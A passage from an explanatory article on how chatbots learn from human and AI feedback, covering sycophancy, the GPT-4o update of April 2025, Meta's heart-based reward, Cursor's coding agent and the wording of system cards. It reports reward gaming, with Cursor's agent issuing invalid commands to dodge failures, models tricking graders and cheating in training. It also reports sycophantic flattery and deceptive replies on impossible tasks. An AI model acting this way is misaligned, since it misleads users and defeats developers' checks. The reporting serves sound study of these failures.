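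Agreement is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge the user's claim as well as the reply. They applied this to three collections of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable:

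| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, the raters in the table most like ordinary chatbot users, strongly favoured agreement on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. This supports the suspicion that people are poor judges of replies to their own mistaken claims, though the collections also differ in their subjects, instructions and chatbots, which could affect the comparison.

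Sycophancy can also grow without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on AI feedback, using scoring guidelines that Claude Opus wrote for 20 values the researchers had chosen as likely to cause sycophancy. The guideline for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the guidelines rewarded the opposite values.

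Putting a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any further training. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures do not show how often deployed chatbots behave this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

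OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

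OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

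An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.60, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither reward has changed.

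OpenAI said in what it called an early assessment that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report results for the same update without the new reward, which would have been the obvious test. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear how much the April update changed their use.

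OpenAI's checks before release failed in different ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, although they also covered topics such as suicide and health.
- In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
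- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users in the live trial responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

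OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, offer some users an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the first account, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several personalities. OpenAI offered no evidence at the time that these plans would have prevented the April release.

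### Meta's reward for hearts

Han and colleagues compared versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to users' heart reactions. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts predicted slightly better whether new users would return in their second week. That correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

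Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts seen in live tests. However, Meta had not trained those versions to maximize the score, so the correlation might not hold for a chatbot that had learned to exploit the reward model.

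The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on judgements by paid annotators, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested all three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Measure | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | None | +9.7% | +28% |
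| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% gain means an increase from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is about 97 extra hearts per million, with a margin of error from 7 to 187.

The chatbot had become more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It had also learned to say goodbye, because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data. Users often sent a heart to close a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row while the user was still typing.

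By Han and colleagues' own figures, the helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the 28% gain, although they write that they achieved that gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers thought it useful mainly for tone.

Despite its name, this method is borderline reinforcement learning, because in each round the policy generated four replies to a prompt and was trained on the one selected using the rewards.

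### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message is often more informative than a heart or a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), from Jason Weston's group at Meta, analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, users tried a request again and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

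The group used these conversations to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. In one, the model revised a reply based on the user's next message, then learned through DPO to prefer the revision to the original. In the other, the model wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's past preferences. The group then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best reply to the worst.

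An OpenAI model compared the Llama model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's habits into account. The Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on revisions. A version trained on replies rewritten without the user's comments won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 percentage points gained did not depend on those comments. In a separate study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the original about 73% of the time.

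Jin and colleagues worked from fixed logs, so users never interacted with the updated model. They had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's before training, so some users' complaints may not have applied to the new replies.

A method published in 2026 needs no reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability a model gives to each token of its reply with the probability it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message:

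A_i = log(π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i))

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is a token of the reply, y_<i is the part of the reply before it, and o is the user's next message. Training makes the token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 before the model saw the objection and 0.05 after, A_i would be log(0.1), or about −2.3, so the model would learn to stop sooner. If the next message is about something else, A_i stays close to zero.

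After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for useful feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. A smaller model improved from 37.9% to 46.1% but did slightly worse on hard maths and coding questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. It could also encourage sycophancy, because a user who wrongly rejects a correct answer may make the model less likely to give it. Their main tests did not measure this. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, which uses a model that can see the shopper's next message to train a copy without access to it.

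Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, trains its coding agent on live users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects these reactions, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a live test, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. In an earlier project, Cursor trained a model on how users responded to its code suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

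Flattery probably has less influence on whether code stays in a project than on whether a user gives a thumbs-up, but the agent still found loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. It also asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed these problems by counting invalid commands as failures and changing the reward for edits.

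### Users, paid judges and tested safeguards

The best argument for learning from users is that they know what they wanted and their reactions keep up with changes in the chatbot and its uses. Paid judgements can go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' choices up to September 2024. On comparisons from live chats in the October batch, it was right 50.3% of the time, little better than chance. Training it on the new comparisons as well raised this to 64.4%. A small group of judges may also miss much of what people want. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten.

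Paid judges have other advantages. They can compare several replies, check facts and follow a rule to rate a necessary correction above agreement that pleases the user. But they need the time, knowledge and instructions to do so, as the crowdworkers who could not look up misconceptions showed.

The evidence favours using live conversations to find out what people ask for and where a chatbot fails, while relying mainly on trained judges for the reward. Nie and colleagues chose this approach for Meta's characters. They found models of user reactions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, so they used these models only to help choose replies for supervised fine-tuning. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, which measures how many people use the characters and how much. Higher engagement does not necessarily mean that users benefit, however,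 since a flattering chatbot could also increase it.

Several safeguards have some experimental support. Reducing the weight for hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 prevented the repeated goodbyes in Meta AI, though not the rise in unsafe replies. Jin and colleagues found that training on revised replies improved their model by 23.4 points when reward models removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy by using Claude 2's reward model to choose among replies after giving it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

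Developers can also limit how far they optimize a chatbot against a reward model. One version of Meta's characters scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time when the reward model compared them on user conversations, but people who used it in the live test engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues then treated win rates above 65% as a warning of over-optimization, and the next three versions did better. The researchers also changed other things, including the training data, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

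Han and colleagues also tried removing ratings that favoured unsafe replies, but this helped only marginally. Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the policy copied the style of earlier messages. Han and colleagues suggest addressing the goodbye problem by counting hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they have not tested this.

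## How chatbots deployed since 2023 are trained

In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said they trained their chatbots partly with RLHF. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training in a few general sentences that did not mention RLHF, although both still used data from people. By then, developers had also begun to base rewards on judgements by AI models, often guided by written principles, and on automatic checks of tasks with a right answer, in addition to human comparisons. Developers that let others download their models, such as Meta with its Llama series, have given the clearest accounts of their training.

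### Llama 2-Chat's two reward models

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, with a long report on its training. Meta started with SFT and found that tens of thousands of carefully written examples worked better than millions from public collections. It stopped collecting examples at 27,540. By then the model's replies were often as good as those the labellers wrote, so Meta moved most of its labelling effort to comparing replies.

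Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, a labeller wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, chose the better one, and rated how much better it was, from "significantly" to "negligibly" better. The company gathered the comparisons in weekly batches and used its newest models to generate the replies, as Anthropic had done in 2022 to keep its reward models reliable.

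The reward model's loss was InstructGPT's with one addition, a margin m that is larger when the labeller saw a bigger difference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

In the earlier example, scores of 1.2 for the preferred reply and 0.4 for the other gave a loss of 0.37. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart. With a margin of zero, which is used when the replies are nearly equal, the loss stays at 0.37.

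Labellers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and Meta trained a reward model for each. This avoided asking one model to learn two standards that conflict, the difficulty that Anthropic's researchers had met with their mixed data. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule combined the scores:

R = R_s if the prompt concerns safety or R_s < 0.15; otherwise R = R_h

Here R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. If a reply to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, the rule gives it 0.1. If its safety score were 0.3, it would get 0.9. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule does not let a high helpfulness score make up for a reply being unsafe.

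Meta produced five successive versions, which it called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four, the largest model generated several replies to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the replies that the reward model scored highest. Because this method trains models to imitate top-scoring replies, these versions were RLHF only in the loose sense, despite their names. Meta added PPO only for the fifth version, starting from a model already fine-tuned in this way.

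The third version of Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta had trained it only on replies from the second version, and fixed the problem by training on the best replies from all earlier versions.

On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called another 31.5% ties, so the two were roughly equal. Meta also compared the fifth version of its model before and after PPO. The version with PPO did better, but the judges were automatic and included the reward models whose scores PPO had trained it to raise.

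### Llama 3's move to DPO

A year later, Meta dropped PPO from its main training method. Its report on Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, had the latest model write between 10 and 30 replies to each prompt, and used the replies that the reward model scored highest for SFT. It then applied DPO to the comparisons. Labellers could also edit the reply they had chosen, in which case the edited reply ranked first, the original choice second and the rejected reply third.

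Meta had tried PPO and similar algorithms, but reported that DPO needed less computing power for large models and did better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. Meta used people's judgements to select examples for Llama 3.1 to imitate and to train it with DPO. Neither method is reinforcement learning against a learned reward.

Yet the model card that Meta published with Llama 3.1 lists SFT and RLHF as the training methods. Someone who read only the card, and not the report, would put Llama 3.1 in the same class as InstructGPT, but "RLHF" is accurate for Llama 3.1 only in its loose sense. Meta had used the same wording in the card for the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, for which it had listed both PPO and DPO, so it may have carried the wording over.

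Meta returned to reinforcement learning with Llama 4 in April 2025. It described a light round of SFT, then reinforcement learning on new replies, then a light round of DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT or DPO limited the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and hurt its results in reasoning, coding and mathematics. In its announcement, Meta focused on choosing hard prompts and did not say whether a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied any of the reward.

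### AI feedback and written principles

Comparisons are slow to collect, and labellers have to read a lot of unpleasant text to teach a model what to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from December 2022, replaced people's judgements of harm with a model's. People wrote a short list of principles, and the model applied them in two stages.

The supervised stage began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not harmless. The researchers gave it harmful requests, and its replies were usually harmful too. They asked it to criticise each reply according to a principle drawn at random from the list, and to rewrite it. They repeated the critique and revision several times with different principles, then fine-tuned a base model on the revised replies.

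In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful request. Another model read both together with a principle and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better. The researchers used its probabilities for the two options as the label:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judging model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, A's share of the total is 0.75, so the reward model learns to prefer A with a probability of 0.75 instead of treating the choice as certain. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. Training on such confident labels led to extreme replies, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

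The reward model learned harmlessness from about 183,000 AI judgements, but it still learned helpfulness from about 135,000 human comparisons. Anthropic then trained the assistant against this reward model with reinforcement learning, combining RLHF for helpfulness with reinforcement learning from AI feedback for harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier ones at a similar level of helpfulness. It also tended to explain its objections where the earlier ones had been evasive. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions, since Anthropic had by then told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

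In May 2023, Anthropic published the principles it was using for its chatbot, Claude. Their sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which mostly explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic said that Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible replies, which serve the same purpose as labellers' comparisons.

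OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4 in 2023. It gave a GPT-4 classifier a rubric written by people and had it sort replies into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style or an answer with forbidden content. OpenAI then used these classifications to provide an extra reward during RLHF.

After users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less so. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. Early tests with real users suggested that sycophantic replies had become 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The results from real users are better evidence, because the fixed test may closely resemble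 the reward. OpenAI did not disclose whether people, a model or both produced the scores used in training. The method was RLHF in the narrow sense if the scores came from a model that had learned from people's judgements, but AI feedback if they came from a model following written instructions.

### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the reply, so no person has to judge it. The program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The Tülu 3 paper called this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became much more prominent with reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

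OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full account of a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers first trained a base model using reinforcement learning without SFT or human comparisons. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its working in the required place. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

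DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the problem provides no training signal. The group average replaces PPO's value function.

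The resulting model was a poor chatbot. Its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore built the released version, R1, in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples that included writing and general questions, and finished with reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds.

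In the last stage of R1's training, reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the policy to exploit their mistakes. Rewards for correct answers in mathematics are much harder to exploit. DeepSeek described the reward models as a way to capture human preferences, but another of its language models, DeepSeek-V3, generated the comparisons used to train the helpfulness model. This stage therefore has the same structure as RLHF but uses AI feedback instead of human comparisons.

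Other Chinese developers combined the sources of reward differently. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Fixed rules scored some replies, and a model compared others with a reference answer. Replies with no reference answer were scored by a reward model trained on human preference data, which is RLHF in the narrow sense. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from the same year, judged pairs of its own replies to open-ended prompts against written criteria. Under one criterion, a reply could not open by praising the user or the question. Moonshot first trained the judging model on preference data, then kept adjusting it with results from tasks with checkable answers.

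Developers can also use checkable rewards outside mathematics when they know something that the model does not. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance because the web browser was disabled or an image the user asked about was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them. Compared with the earlier model o3, deceptive replies fell from 87% to 9% when images were missing and from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken. These tests were similar to the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public test of whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, where the share it correctly declined rose from 44% to 53%.

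A checker also has flaws that a model can exploit. OpenAI warns in the same card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders", because a successful attempt still earns a high reward. Cursor's coding agent exploited such a flaw when it learned to issue invalid commands.

### What human judgement still supplies

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can check. A program cannot reliably test whether a condolence letter is tactful, or how much detail a worried patient wants. For such requests, a developer needs either people's judgements or a model that stands in for them. That model usually depends on human input too. Anthropic's first constitutional judge applied principles that researchers had written, and the assistant that revised its own replies had already been trained with RLHF.

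People also decide what the automated rewards should measure. They write the constitutions, policies and scoring guides, and their mistakes carry over into training, as happened with the guideline that favoured social harmony over correcting the user. They create the tasks too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office and professional work.

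People also check the automatic judges. When OpenAI had a model look for factual errors in GPT-5's replies, people who assessed the same claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The human assessments were still useful for auditing the model.

Developers have automated some of the work of provoking chatbots into bad behaviour, which Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. In OpenAI's tests, the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI still uses human testers, and Anthropic still pays crowdworkers for adversarial testing.

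Some human feedback trains a part of the product other than the models that write the responses. At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of two main models, one fast and one for reasoning, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included how often users preferred the resulting responses and when they switched models. This training teaches the router which model to choose but does not change what either model writes.

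### The changing wording of system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Most begin with a short section on training, and these sections have become less informative about RLHF.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, according to its report of March 2023. Its GPT-4.5 card of February 2025 still lists SFT and RLHF, alongside newer methods, and says they were similar to those used for GPT-4o. The training section of the GPT-5 card, published six months later, mentions neither. It lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the sources of data, and says that the reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and its preview card for GPT-5.6 repeat this description of the data.

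The wording of the GPT-5 card isn't evidence for or against RLHF. Human trainers might write example replies for SFT, compare replies for a reward model, or set maths problems. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI mentions is for reasoning and could rely entirely on checkable answers. Even so, the earlier practice of fine-tuning with RLHF may well have continued.

OpenAI also dropped the mention of people when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It wrote only that it had trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, then repeated the paragraph about reasoning. OpenAI still used data from people, however. Its public summary of the model's training data for the European Union, completed the day before the release, lists text written by people, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to users' privacy settings), and data created by OpenAI and its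 contractors. The summary also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

Even the fuller document doesn't show whether the model was trained with RLHF. The European form covers where data came from, not what the developer did with it, and OpenAI doesn't mention comparisons, ratings or reward models there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) comes closest, crediting improvements in the model's behaviour to changes that ranged from its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning thus influenced the model's behaviour as well as its skill at solving problems, but the grader could have been a person, a reward model, a model with a rubric or a program.

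Anthropic's cards changed in much the same way, though later. They named RLHF and Constitutional AI as methods for Claude 2 in July 2023, and "human feedback" and Constitutional AI for Claude 3 and Claude 4. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 named reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* accordingly lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

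A separate paragraph in the June card covers crowd workers, who "help improve our models through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing the better of two or more replies, which is usually the first step in collecting RLHF data. But Anthropic could also use these choices to train a model through DPO or to decide which version to release. The paragraph is also about Anthropic's models in general, not Fable 5 specifically.

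Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 kept both statements, changing only "substantial" to "rigorous". So did the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic also reviewed cases of the model cheating in its reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic therefore confirms that it used reinforcement learning on this model and that people select preferences to improve its models. It does not state that these preferences supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, as the narrow sense of RLHF requires.

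Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's training section and earlier ones.

Google disclosed more in its technical reports. In December 2023, it described the full sequence used for the first Gemini models: SFT, training a reward model on human feedback, and RLHF. According to its 2025 report, Google kept these three stages for Gemini 2.5 but put more computing power into reinforcement learning and made greater use of checkable rewards and of models as judges. The report's discussion of safety refers to reinforcement learning from both human feedback and "critic" feedback, which comes from a model that grades replies.

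The table lists these statements by date. "Stated" means that the developer names RLHF or describes reinforcement learning against a reward learned from human judgements. "Undisclosed" means that the developer's account leaves open whether the model was trained with RLHF. OpenAI's last entry is GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026.

| System | Date | What the developer states | RLHF in the narrow sense |
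|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Fine-tuning with RLHF, with extra rewards from a classifier | Stated |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | RLHF and Constitutional AI | Stated |
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | SFT, selection of top-scoring replies, then PPO with two reward models | Stated |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | SFT, a reward model and RLHF | Stated |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Report: SFT on selected replies, and DPO in place of PPO. Model card: SFT and RLHF | Ruled out by the report, despite the card |
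| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Checkable rewards, then reward models as well; helpfulness comparisons made by a model | Not for helpfulness; undisclosed for safety |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | SFT and RLHF, with newer methods | Stated |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning, then DPO | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Several rewards, one from a model trained on human preferences | Stated |
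| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | SFT, reward models and reinforcement learning, with human and AI feedback | Stated |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Checkable rewards and the model's judgements of its own replies | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Data from users and human trainers; reinforcement learning for reasoning | Undisclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback | Stated |
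| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | "Substantial post-training and fine-tuning"; crowd workers select preferences | Undisclosed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | "Rigorous post-training and fine-tuning"; crowd workers select preferences | Undisclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | As for Opus 5, with a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; data from people listed only in the European summary | Undisclosed |
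| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No meaningful change from earlier cards, according to Mowshowitz | Undisclosed |

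## How comparisons of models record RLHF

Researchers who compare chatbots often reduce each one's training to a tick or a cross in a column headed "RLHF". A chatbot that learned from human judgements by imitation can get the same cross as a base model trained without any. Some published tables also contradict what the developers reported.

### Hugging Face's table of January 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published an early comparison of this kind, *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023), eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its table covers five chatbots. The RLHF row has crosses for LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, and ticks for Sparrow, ChatGPT/InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Some plain-text copies lose the ticks and keep the crosses, so anyone who reuses the row should check it against the original page.

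All five marks agree with the developers' accounts if "RLHF" is used in its narrow sense. But the crosses don't show that LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 also learned from people's judgements. The ticks also cover methods that differ in whether people or a model made the judgements. Hugging Face's accompanying text lists Anthropic's Constitutional AI among the methods that use human preferences, though a model supplied the judgements of harmlessness.

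The details in the ChatGPT column are less reliable than its tick. OpenAI had not documented ChatGPT, so Hugging Face used details of InstructGPT, which it described as "believed to have served as a foundation of ChatGPT", although OpenAI had called the two models siblings. The resulting column mixes the two. It gives InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters and 12,700 fine-tuning examples, but names GPT-3.5 as the base model, which is correct only for ChatGPT. Hugging Face warned that ChatGPT had probably used many more examples, but gave no such warning about its size, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

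The article ends with open questions, including how much reinforcement learning matters in learning from human feedback and whether Sparrow's training made it safer than LaMDA's did. Readers can't answer them from the table, because the five chatbots also differ in their base models, sizes and data.

### Survey tables with an RLHF column

Surveys written in prose have room to describe BlenderBot 3 properly. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) says that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and Sparrow and ChatGPT with RLHF, which matches the developers' reports. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) could give the impression that BlenderBot 3 was also trained with reinforcement learning. It proposes a standard document for reinforcement learning systems and uses BlenderBot 3 as an example, with users' feedback as "a kind of 'reward signal'" for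 later updates. This is reasonable for a product that Meta planned to keep retraining, but the developers describe no reinforcement learning in the version they released.

The best-known table is in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, which had a major update in March 2026. The table has separate columns for instruction tuning and RLHF, and covers models with more than 10 billion parameters and a public paper. BlenderBot 3 meets both criteria but has no row. ChatGPT and the text-davinci models also have no rows.

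The existing rows correctly record RLHF for InstructGPT and Sparrow but omit some other training. LaMDA, like GPT-3, has no tick in either column, although Google fine-tuned it on human labels. Sparrow has a tick for RLHF but none for instruction tuning, although DeepMind also fine-tuned it on replies that raters preferred. The survey treats instruction tuning as another name for supervised fine-tuning, so by its own definition LaMDA and Sparrow should both have a tick for instruction tuning. The LaMDA row may refer to the base model, but it isn't labelled that way.

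Mistakes can spread when researchers adapt such tables. *Spoken Language Intelligence of Large Language Models for Language Learning* (2023) took most of its table from another source and added a note that GPT-3.5 is "an upgraded version of GPT-3 with RLHF". This is wrong for two GPT-3.5 models: code-davinci-002, which is a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME instead. The table also has no mark for Vicuna in either column, although Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

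In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and listed whether each model had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. They marked all five of OpenAI's "InstructGPT" models as having gone through both. This is right for text-davinci-003, but OpenAI's model index puts text-davinci-002, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 under FeedME, so at least three of the five RLHF marks are wrong.

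Other details in the table suggest how this happened. It dates text-davinci-002 to January 2022, when OpenAI announced InstructGPT, about two months before the model appeared. It also lists GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens for the model, although text-davinci-002 had a newer base model. Burnell and colleagues took their information from a survey and from the papers that introduced the models. For OpenAI's API models, they presumably used the InstructGPT paper, which describes a different set of models.

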